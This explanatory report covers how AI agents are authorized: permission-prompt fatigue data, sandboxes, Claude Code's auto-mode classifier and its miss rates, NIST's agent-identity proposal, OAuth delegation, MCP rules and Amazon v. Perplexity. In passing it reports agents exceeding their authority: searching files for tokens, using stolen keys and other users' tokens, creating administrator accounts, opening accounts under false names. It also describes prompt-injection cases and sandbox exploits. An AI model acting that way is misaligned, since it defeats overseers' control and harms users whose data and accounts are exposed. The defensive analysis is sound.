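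Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent whose order waits in a queue. The system approved the order under version 41 of the agent's authority. Before the order goes out, market conditions change, the agent's trading limit falls and the version becomes 42. A program that trusts the old approval would still send the order. Shajari's system sends it only if

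version at approval = version now.

The order fails this test and needs a new decision. For full protection, the system must compare the versions and carry out the action as one step, because the limit could otherwise change between the comparison and the action. Shajari tested the design only in simulated trading.

A version number for the agent's authority doesn't show whether the target has changed. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, ZTAC, that would catch the swapped folder. It identifies the actual object before deciding whether to allow an operation, then confirms at the moment of use that the operation reaches the same object.

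Rashidi describes a flaw in Claude Code, since fixed, that could let a project's code run before the user agreed to trust the project.

### What approval rates show about attention

Coding agents have long relied on people to decide whether to permit their actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). About 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

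Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, write that most users of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent controlled through messaging apps, choose "allow always" for convenience. They attribute this to a Microsoft security assessment but give no percentage. They also describe flaws that made OpenClaw run a different command from the one it had shown for approval, so even an attentive user could not rely on the approval prompt.

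Users who choose "allow always" may have already considered the risk. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) found that OpenClaw users decided what the agent could access when they installed it, not during tasks. One user ran it on a rented server to keep it away from personal files, so approving everything may have been reasonable in that case.

High approval rates are weak evidence about whether users are paying attention, because most requests are harmless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, an attentive user who refuses only that one approves 99.9% of requests, while a user who never reads them approves 100%. Anthropic's 97% approval rate therefore doesn't show which kind of user is more common. To find out, researchers have to plant a dangerous request and see who refuses it.

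Anthropic ran this test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This difference is much better evidence of fatigue than the 97% figure, though testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers also had less reason to care about damage because they were not working on their own projects.

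Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They probably read plans more carefully, but they may also reject a plan because they want it improved, so the two rates don't measure the same thing.

Research on phones had predicted approval fatigue. *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015) warned that people who are often asked about harmless requests may come to approve everything. But *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) found that phone users denied 60% of requests on average, so people do not automatically approve every prompt. Coding agents differ from phone apps in that their commands usually serve a task the user has just set, while an app may request private data for reasons unrelated to what its user is doing.

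### Asking less often

The best argument for asking users to approve fewer actions is that their attention is limited and should go to decisions that matter. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, one type of user had to give a quarter as many confirmations with MiniScope's grouped permissions as with a separate permission for each operation. MiniScope still asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the type of user. A language model invented the requests and simulated some of the choices, so these figures are only rough guides to real use.

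A user's earlier answer to a permission request may not fit a new situation. In the 2017 phone study, a system that asked once and reused the answer went against the user's wishes about one time in seven. Such a mistake could do more harm with an agent, because permission to run any Python script covers almost anything a computer can do. Anthropic reports that such broad rules are common among Claude Code users. Permissions that expire when a subtask ends would limit the problem, but users would have to answer more questions.

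### Limiting the environment

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach. An agent inside a sandbox can work without asking permission for each command. Anthropic says sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use.

A sandbox's protection doesn't depend on anyone's attention or judgement. Anthropic notes that any defence based on probability will miss some cases, whereas an agent in a sound sandbox with no network access cannot send files out. This limit works equally well against mistakes, planted instructions and reckless behaviour by the model.

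The 84% figure counts avoided questions and doesn't measure how much harm was prevented. A sandbox also protects only what it encloses. Anthropic warns that an agent with network access can still leak any data it can read, and can still change project files if the sandbox lets it write to them. Sandboxes also take effort to maintain, since each new tool needs its own configuration. Rashidi adds that capable models have found and exploited weaknesses deliberately planted in containers, which are a common basis for sandboxes.

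Another option is to let the agent work on a copy of the files, so that the user can inspect or undo the changes. Rashidi describes a proposal to build this into the file system, based on 290 public reports of agent misuse. Its designers found that users often had to choose between unrestricted access and constant approvals. The user can undo changes to files this way, but not an email the agent has already sent.

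### Automated review

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that checks each risky call before it runs. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. The classifier's quick first stage errs towards blocking, and its second stage reasons about whatever the first one flagged. The agent receives the reason for a refusal and can try a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

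Fatigue doesn't affect a classifier, and it can apply rules that a hurried user would forget. In the test with planted commands, auto mode blocked 89% of the commands the testers saw. By default, auto mode also blocks an agent from searching files for other tokens after a failed login, which is what PocketOS's agent did.

The second stage spares users many interruptions but misses more dangerous actions. In Anthropic's first tests, it reduced wrongly blocked calls from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary traffic but raised the share of overeager actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Later tests used other kinds of actions, and Apollo Research, a safety company, supplied one set of attacks.

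| Actions tested | Share that auto mode missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| 1,053 planted dangerous commands | 11% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after improvements | 7% |

*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites outside testing that found a much worse miss rate, as high as 81%. In those tests, 36.8% of actions fell outside the classifier's scope. Anthropic's design lets an agent edit files inside the project without review, on the grounds that a developer can inspect and reverse them. The reported miss rate therefore depends on which actions a test includes and whether it counts those that skip the classifier.

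Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This favours auto mode, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

In another test, by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The classifier accounts for little of this result, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average without it. Automated review made a clearer difference for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reducing the success rate from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%.

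When Anthropic examined auto mode's misses, it found that the classifier had usually detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) found that such checkers do better when given a clear statement of what the user has authorised. But a checker can also rely too heavily on the user's words. In *Ajar* (2026), auto mode allowed every call that the researchers had requested in the user's own message. Auto mode would therefore be a weak defence against an attacker who has taken over the user's account.

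Claude Code's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. The agent therefore can't persuade it to make a bad decision, and text planted in a web page doesn't reach it. But the classifier may also lack information that would show a command is dangerous, such as that a volume holds a production database. Codex's checker reads shortened tool results and can look things up, which gives it more information but also exposes it to planted text. Anthropic has since given Claude Code's classifier selected facts from outside the conversation, such as whether there is any unsaved work before a command that could discard it.

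*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends judging permission systems by the attacks they stop, the actions they wrongly refuse, the delay they add and the burden they place on users. By these measures, a sandbox is the best first step when the work fits inside one, because its limits still hold when a reviewer makes a mistake. Automated review is better suited to actions that must leave the sandbox, and it appears to work much better than users routinely clicking to approve.

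Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Asking for approval less often probably won't be enough to make that review reliable, since testers in Anthropic's study caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Someone responsible for a database who can see that a command would delete it should do much better, but the study did not test reviewers in that position.

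## The NIST proposal for agent identity

Permission checks such as auto mode run on the agent's side of a connection. The mail service or database at the other end receives only a credential with each request. In a February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) proposed a project on how such credentials should identify an agent and limit what it can do. The NCCoE builds example security systems from commercial products.

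### Scope and status

Booth and colleagues propose a project to apply existing identity standards to agents inside companies and public agencies. It would cover how to distinguish agents from people, grant them access, link each one to the user it acts for, log its actions, and trace the prompts and data behind them. They suggest three use cases: agents that help staff with everyday work such as calendars and policy documents, agents that analyse security data and respond to it, and agents that write and deploy software.

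The project would initially exclude external agents from untrusted sources. It would cover OpenAI's package server, where many of the company's own runs shared a credential, but not Hugging Face's side of the same incident, where another company's agents used stolen customer tokens.

Much of the design is still open. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task, what counts as strong authentication for an agent, and how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action. They also ask about agents that combine data from several sources, because a user may be allowed to see each source but not what the agent can work out from all of them.

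The public could comment on the paper until 2 April. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a talk by one of the paper's co-authors, reports over 600 formal responses. Several of the published responses come from companies that sell identity or fraud-detection software, so they are weak evidence of what most respondents wanted.

By mid-November, NIST had still not settled on a design. The status on NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was "Soliciting Comments". (The page uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the concept paper uses "AI".) The centre had released a summary of the responses and was taking further comments on a rolling basis, but it had not yet published a draft project description. The final product would be a practice guide with a working example.

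In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens, which it had recommended in draft to companies deploying agents. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that the guidelines cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens. A second post on agent identity, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed in October.

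The concept paper lists six candidate standards, which do different jobs.

| Standard | What it would do for an agent |
|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Give the running program an identity |
| OAuth | Grant access through tokens |
| OpenID Connect | Confirm who the user is |
| SCIM | Create, update and remove identities across many systems |
| Next Generation Access Control | Express detailed access policies and update them when something changes |
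| MCP | Connect the agent to tools and data |

### How a program gets an identity

Suppose the travel agent has the conference dates and needs to reserve a flight with the travel agency. The agent runs as a program on one of the company's servers, and it first has to prove which program it is. A password in a configuration file could prove this, but anyone who found the file could use the password.

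SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) offers a way to do this without a stored password. In SPIRE, the software that implements it, a small helper process on each machine first proves to a central server which machine it is running on, for example with a document signed by the cloud provider. When the travel agent starts and asks for an identity, the helper asks the operating system about the program, such as which account and container it runs in. It compares the answers with entries that an administrator has registered. If they match, the program receives a name such as

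spiffe://company.example/travel-agent/run-4821

along with a private key and a certificate that links the key to the name. The certificate expires quickly, often within an hour, and SPIRE replaces it automatically.

The company has to decide how specific the name should be. Identity consultant Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that engineers discussed the difference between identifying a piece of software and identifying one running copy of it at a November meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth. If every copy of the travel agent had the same name, a log could not show which run had made a request. OpenAI had this problem with its package server. Giving each run its own name solves the problem, but the company then has to register and remove identities for agents that may exist for only a few minutes.

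The certificate shows that the expected program is running in the expected place, but not what the model inside has read. An agent that has just opened a hostile email therefore receives the same identity as any other.

### From the user's consent to a token

The agent also needs the employee's authority. She grants it through an OAuth login, this time with the company's own login service, and the harness receives a token that represents her consent.

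The harness then makes a token exchange, under the standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues. It sends the company's token service the consent token and the agent's own credential, and asks for a token to use at the travel agency. The token service checks both, applies the company's policy, and signs a new token. In simplified form, it contains:

```
{
  "iss":   "https://login.company.example",
  "sub":   "employee-2207",
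  "act":   { "sub": "spiffe://company.example/travel-agent/run-4821" },
  "aud":   "https://api.travelagency.example",
  "scope": "fares.search flights.hold",
  "exp":   "10:05",
  "jti":   "c81e"
}
```

A real token gives the expiry time as a number of seconds since 1970. Each field helps with a different problem.

| Field | Meaning | What it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| iss (issuer) | The token service that signed the token | Tokens from an issuer the agency does not trust |
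| sub (subject) | The employee whose rights the agent is using | Use of rights she does not have |
| act (actor) | The agent using those rights | The agent's actions appearing as her own |
| aud (audience) | The service the token is for | A dishonest service reusing the token elsewhere |
| scope | The permitted operations | A purchase, when she agreed only to a reservation |
| exp (expiry) | When the token stops working | Use of an old token found in a file or log |
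| jti (token ID) | A unique number for this token | Confusion in the logs between two similar tokens |

When the agent asks for operation r at time t, the agency checks that it trusts the issuer and that the signature is valid. It then accepts the request only if

aud = the agency, t < exp, and r ∈ scope.

It also checks its own records, because the employee may have lost the right to book travel since the token was issued. Finally, it logs the operation, the employee, the agent and the token's number. The token in this example is a bearer token, so a thief could use a copy until 10:05 unless the token service had bound it to the agent's key.

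Everything in the token depends on the employee's initial consent. If someone else has taken over the employee's account, the token service will issue a valid token for the wrong person. Pindrop has a commercial interest in this problem because it sells software for detecting fake voices, but its concern is valid. It asked NIST to address the problem directly, because a fraudster can now convincingly simulate a person's approval in a phone call or video meeting.

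### An agent that hires another agent

Suppose the travel agent hands the search for a cheap fare to a second agent that specialises in comparing prices. The token service can make another exchange, this time using the travel agent's token and the fare agent's credential. The fields that change are:

```
"act":   { "sub": "spiffe://company.example/fare-agent/run-93",
           "act": { "sub": "spiffe://company.example/travel-agent/run-4821" } },
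"scope": "fares.search",
"exp":   "10:03"
```

The actor field now lists the fare agent, which is making the request, and a nested entry lists the travel agent that delegated the task to it. The employee is still the subject. Under the token exchange standard, the agency must base its decision on the current actor and treat earlier actors as information only. If the agency distrusts the travel agent, it therefore has to rely on the company's token service to refuse the exchange.

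Permissions should only shrink along such a chain. For each new token,

scope(child) ⊆ scope(parent) and exp(child) ≤ exp(parent).

If every exchange follows this rule, and the first token grants only rights the employee has, no agent in the chain can have a right that she lacks. The exchange standard allows a token service to work this way but does not require it, so the company has to write the rule into its policy. Transaction Tokens, a specification that NIST mentions in its August post, is meant to carry the limits along a chain of people and agents so that access narrows at each step.

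The rule is easy to check when both scopes come from the same list, but harder when the second agent uses a different service, because somebody has to decide whether a hotel's "rooms.view" falls within an airline's "fares.search".

Containment is also not enough for anything that agents can use up. Suppose the travel agent has a budget b of €1,000 and hires three agents, each with a budget of €1,000. None has a larger budget than its parent, but together they can spend €3,000. The company needs

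b₁ + b₂ + b₃ ≤ b,

so it has to divide the money in advance or keep a running total somewhere. A token checked on its own cannot show what the other two agents have spent.

The travel agent could avoid all this by giving the fare agent a token that contains only the employee's name, but the fare agent would then be impersonating her.

| Situation | With delegation | With impersonation |
|---|---|---|
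| The company reads the log | It finds the fare agent, the travel agent and the employee | It finds only the employee |
| The fare agent tries to reserve a flight | The agency refuses, because the scope covers only searches | The agency accepts if the employee's token allows it |
| The company wants to stop the fare agent | It can withdraw that agent's access | It has to cancel the employee's token, which stops every agent using it |

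If the travel agent passed on its own token instead, the log would at least show that an agent was involved, but it would identify the wrong agent. NIST warns that shared credentials are a particular problem in finance and health care, where organisations need non-repudiation (evidence that keeps a person from later denying an action).

### Why revocation is hard

Suppose the company discovers at 10:01 that somebody has tampered with the fare agent. The agency checks tokens without contacting the company, so it wouldn't know that the company had cancelled one. The agency could instead check every request with the company's token service. Cancellation would then take effect immediately, but each request would take longer, and nobody could book anything while the token service was down.

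Short expiry times are the usual compromise, but in a chain they work only if each child token expires no later than its parent. Suppose tokens last five minutes and the token service gives each new one a full five minutes. The company cancels the first token, but an agent further down the chain exchanges its own token just before it expires, and the next agent does the same. After n further exchanges, access can continue for up to

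5 × (n + 1) minutes,

or 25 minutes after four exchanges. If every child inherits its parent's expiry time, all access ends within five minutes. A longer task then has to go back regularly to the employee's original grant for new tokens, which gives the company a place to stop it.

The number of tokens also grows quickly. If an agent hires three others, each of those hires three, and each of the newest agents hires three more, there are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 agents. To cancel one branch, the token service must record which token came from which. If part of the branch runs at another company, that company may have exchanged the token for one of its own, which only that company can cancel.

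Revoking an agent's access also doesn't undo what the agent has already done with it. For example, cancelling the credential that OpenAI's models used to create administrator accounts would not have removed those accounts. Revocation doesn't recover data that an agent has already copied, either. In a comment under NIST's August post, a representative of the software project Atsign says that revocation should extend to data already delivered, and that Atsign's system can do this. That could work only where the software holding the copy enforces the revocation, so it would not recover a file that an agent had emailed to a stranger.

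### How MCP uses these standards

MCP's main software kits have nearly half a billion downloads a month, according to Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) in *The 2026-07-28 Specification*. MCP relies on OAuth for access. If the travel agency offers its booking service through an MCP server and the harness sends a request without a token, the server replies with the location of a document that lists the token services it accepts. The harness sends the employee to one of these services to log in, then requests a token with that MCP server as its audience.

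Since June 2025, MCP has required servers to reject tokens that were not issued for them. A server also may not pass the agent's token on to another system, such as an airline's, and must get a separate token for that system. If servers could forward tokens, the airline could not tell whether a request came from the agent or from the MCP server, and a dishonest server could use the employee's token on any system that accepted it. An MCP server on the user's own computer often takes its credential from a settings file instead, so these rules would not have protected a token like the one PocketOS left in a file.

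The first version of MCP, published in November 2024, had no authorization rules. Its maintainers have since made them stricter on four occasions, according to Dhamsania (2026) in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*. A server built for an earlier version may still follow weaker rules, so a company has to check a server's version before relying on the current ones. The latest version, from 28 July 2026, makes six refinements to how MCP uses OAuth and OpenID Connect. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* says they concern finding the right token service, validating its responses and keeping access during long-running work.

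MCP also supports step-up authorization, in which an agent starts with a narrow scope and requests more when a task needs it. The travel agent could start with permission to search fares and request permission to reserve a flight only after finding one. This partly solves the problem of setting least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can predict, but it gives the user more requests to approve.

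By contrast, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an extension for companies that has been stable since June 2026, lets a company decide centrally which MCP servers its staff can use. An employee gets access to all of them with a single login. Carleton (2026), in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, names Anthropic, Microsoft and the identity company Okta among the adopters. The single login reduces the consent fatigue that NIST warns about, because the employee no longer has to approve each connection. But it shows only that she is at work, so the company's policy has to determine what her agent may do.

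MCP's current rules concern the user and the client software, and do not yet appear to give each agent its own identity or record a chain of agents. In August, *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) listed agent identity among the priorities for coming versions. In November, Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026) announced a move to two releases a year in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*. They were still organising the next release, so it will probably not arrive before 2027.

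### Competing drafts

The standards for the basic request already exist, but engineers are still working on the parts specific to agents. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, but it has no formal standing unless a working group adopts it, and it may still change a great deal before publication. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) compares several proposals, two of which happen to share a name.

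| Proposal | What it concerns | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Identity Management System (AIMS) | Managing the identities of agents | Adopted by the IETF's working group on workload identity |
| AAuth, by Hardt | Agent authorization | Under consideration at the OpenID Foundation |
| AAuth, by Rosenberg and White | An extension of OAuth for agents | Individual draft |
| Workload Authorization Grant | Access for agents that a service has not seen before | Individual draft |
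| AUDIT | Records of what agents did and for whom | Exploratory session, no working group yet |

Flanagan (2026) reports in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that the OAuth working group held extra meetings in September and October to discuss whether its old assumptions still hold. The exploratory session on auditing in November did not allow presentations of specific solutions. According to the IETF agenda, participants discussed how logging differs from auditing and what a future group should cover. Companies can't yet buy a product that follows an agreed internet standard for tamper-proof records across several organisations.

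### The case for new identifiers

The travel agency could check the agent's token because it already trusted the company's token service. Suppose the agent instead finds a small hotel abroad that has never dealt with the company. The hotel receives a correctly signed token from an issuer it doesn't know. It can't tell from the token whether the issuer is a real employer or somebody who set up a website that morning.

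South also found that existing methods become difficult to use when agents cross between organisations. Booth and colleagues leave untrusted outside agents for a possible later project, so critics can fairly say that NIST has started with the easier part. Aegis Labs (2026) told NIST that identity systems built for people and service accounts do not extend cleanly to agents, which need a separate identity class. astral100 (2026), in *Re*, supports the focus on enterprise standards but asks NIST to add decentralised identifiers for open networks.

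A decentralised identifier, or DID, is a name that leads to a document containing a public key. Whoever holds the private key can prove control of the name, and no login service has to issue the name. Since anybody can create a DID, the agent also presents a signed credential from a body the hotel trusts, such as a trade register or an insurer. The credential might state that the key belongs to an agent run by a particular company, which accepts liability for bookings of up to €5,000. The hotel can check the signature itself and knows whom to pursue if the guest never arrives. SpruceID, which wrote *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), builds software for such credentials.

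This approach could greatly reduce the number of trust arrangements. If each of n services has to set up trust with each of m companies, they need n × m arrangements, or a million for 1,000 services and 1,000 companies. If every company instead gets its credential from one accreditor that every service trusts, they need only n + m, or 2,000.

The identifier could also stay the same when the agent moves to another cloud provider, so a service could consider the agent's past conduct. A commenter from the security company Hushmesh says under NIST's August post that an agent inherits all the weaknesses of the organisation that runs it, including its infrastructure, staff and handling of keys. When agents from several organisations work together, a service depends on all of them. OpenAI's agents showed the danger when they used a stolen signing key to make valid tokens in other users' names. If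 each agent had its own key, stealing one would expose only that agent.

### The case for extending existing standards

The saving in the hotel example comes from the shared accreditor, which does not require a new kind of identifier. Browsers already work this way, trusting a limited number of certificate authorities to vouch for millions of websites. Organisations that use SPIFFE can also choose to trust one another's certificates. An accreditor of agents would have its own signing key, and anyone who stole it could create false credentials for any number of agents.

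*Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell, 2026) shows how OAuth might handle agents that a service has not seen before. The service decides once to trust a platform that hosts agents. The platform then signs a statement naming each agent with an identifier that it never reuses, and the service accepts the agent without an administrator having to register it first. The service's own policy still determines what the agent can do. The draft has co-authors at Anthropic and OpenAI, which both run very large numbers of agents and so have an interest in making it work. But it helps only when the service trusts the agent's platform, and it covers only agents acting for themselves, leaving those acting for a user to other standards.

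A new identifier would not stop agents from making up identities. Mythos 5 opened accounts under false names, and it could have created DIDs just as easily. A service could require a credential from a recognised accreditor, but it would then turn away people and small developers who had none. OpenAI's agents used other people's tokens at Hugging Face, so a credential naming OpenAI would have identified them only if they had chosen to present it.

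Tying every agent permanently to its owner also reduces the owner's privacy. Flanagan describes a traveller whose agent looks for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. Services that all saw the same identifier could combine their data about her. Flanagan points out that a service can often check an agent's authority without knowing who granted it. The agent could use a different identifier at each service, and the accreditor could reveal the owner after serious harm. But people would then have to trust the accreditor with a detailed record of their lives.

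The critics are right about where the gap is, but the identifier's format is probably the smaller part of it. A token's actor field can hold a DID as easily as a SPIFFE name, so companies could combine the two approaches. The hotel would still lack an institution that checks who runs an agent, withdraws its approval when something goes wrong, and can make the owner pay, because neither approach provides one by itself.

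Agents that act for private individuals may be harder still. NIST concedes that a business has little or no control over a customer's agent and may not be able to tell the agent from the customer, especially if the customer has given it their password. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is exploring credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but the work is at an early stage. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

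### Misuse of a valid permission

Suppose the travel agent finds last year's invitation and reserves a flight for the wrong week. Its token identifies the right employee, a registered agent and the right travel agency, and its scope covers reservations. The agency has no reason to reject the request, and the log will accurately record the wrong booking. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, compares identity to knowing who is at the door, which isn't enough to decide whether to open it. Another commenter under NIST's post writes that permissions "control the reach but not what the agent does" with them.

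The same is true when an outsider is involved. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, a planted instruction passed from one agent to another until a messaging agent emailed private data to a stranger. Tokens that recorded the whole chain would have identified each agent correctly and still let the email through if the last agent had permission to send it. Shrinking permissions could have stopped it, because the user had asked only for a Slack message and the agent didn't need access to email. Booth and colleagues ask about prompt injection, including what can limit the damage after an attack succeeds.

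More detailed permissions would leave less room for misuse. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that NIST mentions, let a token specify one return flight on particular dates for no more than €600. The agency could then refuse a booking for the wrong week, as long as the dates in the token came from the employee. If the agent took them from last year's invitation and she approved them without checking, the token would authorise the wrong flight.

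## Amazon v. Perplexity and the right to refuse an agent

Tokens that identify an agent inside a company, like those in the NIST proposal, are useful to services that accept agents, but some services would rather refuse them. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company whose web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. The lawsuit raises two questions that earlier law doesn't clearly answer: who is accessing a website when an agent does the clicking, and whether the site's owner can refuse an agent that the customer wants to use.

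### How Comet shops

In a court brief supporting Perplexity, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, describes Comet as having three parts: a browser and an assistant, which run on the user's computer, and AI models, which run on Perplexity's servers. If a user asks for a pack of batteries, the browser loads an Amazon page and the assistant sends a screenshot to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back the next action, such as a click on the "buy" button, and the browser sends the resulting request to Amazon. By this account, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

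When the user logs in, Amazon gives the browser a cookie, a string of characters that the browser sends back with each later request. The cookie works much like a bearer token. Amazon receives the same cookie whether the user or Comet's assistant clicked, so Comet impersonates its user, with the user's consent.

Perplexity says login credentials stay on the user's device, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025). Amazon alleges that Comet sends private account information to Perplexity's servers, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026). Both statements can be true, because a screenshot of an order page shows private information but no password.

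### What each side claims

Amazon says it requires agents to identify themselves so that it can protect its customers and control who enters private accounts. In its complaint, quoted in Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon accuses Comet of posing as a human customer using Google Chrome. The accusation refers to Comet's user-agent string, a short text containing the browser's name and version. Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

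Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also argues that criminals can hijack Comet. That concern is reasonable, since the browser company Brave showed that text planted on a Reddit page could make Comet give an attacker email from the user's Gmail and control of their Perplexity account.

Perplexity holds that an assistant acts with its user's rights. Payments Dive reports that the company accuses Amazon of not believing in people's "right to hire labor". Constellation Research's *Perplexity, Amazon AI agent spat just the start* quotes it as saying that an assistant "must be indistinguishable from you". Perplexity believes Amazon's real objection is that agents don't look at advertisements and can't be persuaded to buy more.

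Amazon has a commercial interest in the outcome. It sells sponsored places in its search results and has its own shopping chatbot. It has also tested a feature that buys from other companies' websites, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. These interests don't make its security argument wrong, but they are a reason to doubt that security is its only motive.

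Neither comparison fits well. Unlike Comet, a delivery app runs its own shop front and takes orders under its own name. A human assistant usually works for one employer, while the same software acts for all of Comet's users, so one flaw can affect them all. *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* points out that the browsers Vivaldi and Brave also often use Chrome's user-agent string, because sites treat unfamiliar browsers badly. But those browsers conceal only which program a person is using, whereas Comet also concealed that software was choosing what to click.

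### The computer-access law

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. The CFAA forbids intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorization or exceeding the access one has. Violations can be crimes, and victims can also sue. To win, Amazon must show that Perplexity itself accessed its servers, that it lacked authorization, and that it obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in damage.

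The closest earlier case was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power ran a website that showed people their updates from several social networks in one place. With its users' permission, it used their private Facebook data to send promotional messages, and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held Power liable because it needed Facebook's permission as well as its users'.

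Later rulings narrowed the law. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to see certain information don't break the CFAA by looking at it for an improper purpose. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that collecting data from public web pages is not access without authorization. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that *hiQ* protects Comet too, because most Amazon pages are public. That argument doesn't cover the checkout or a customer's order history, which require a login.

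### The injunction and the appeal

On 9 March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction to keep Comet out of customers' password-protected accounts until the case ended. She relied on *Power Ventures* and found that a user's permission does not necessarily amount to authorization from Amazon, according to The Fashion Law's *Court Blocks Perplexity from Accessing Amazon in Agentic AI Lawsuit*. The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March.

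At the hearing in June, Amazon's lawyer argued that cutting the connection to Perplexity would stop the shopping, so the user could not be the only one accessing the site. *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* responds that this is only a result of the agent's current design, because Perplexity could put a smaller model on the user's computer and the agent would then keep working. According to Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key to enter Amazon's computers, and added that much of the case "turns on the proper analogy".

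The court chose a different analogy and cancelled the injunction on 4 August because Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had accessed its servers at all. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. Perplexity's servers do not communicate directly with Amazon's, and the CFAA applies to persons, whereas the assistant is a tool. The court therefore treated the user as the one accessing Amazon's servers. In *Power Ventures*, the court had assumed that Power itself accessed Facebook and had focused on whether that access was authorized.

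The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser.

The ruling is less convincing on the California law, which defines access broadly enough to include causing input to a computer. Perplexity's servers determine each click, so they arguably cause input to Amazon's computers. The court replied that the question is still which person accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this person is the user.

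Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case on 18 August, according to FindLaw (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint in which it relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The August ruling depends on Perplexity's servers not having contacted Amazon's, so evidence that they did would remove its factual basis.

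| Question | Position after the August ruling |
|---|---|
| Who accesses Amazon when Comet shops from the user's computer? | The user, on the evidence so far |
| Does a user's permission override a site's refusal? | Undecided for Comet. It did not in *Power Ventures* |
| Can Amazon ban agents through its terms of service? | The court left Amazon free to set such terms for its users |
| Must an agent identify itself? | Argued, but not decided |

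Perplexity therefore won without establishing that an agent has its user's rights. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." A developer whose agent runs on the developer's servers and contacts a shop from there might lose under *Power Ventures*.

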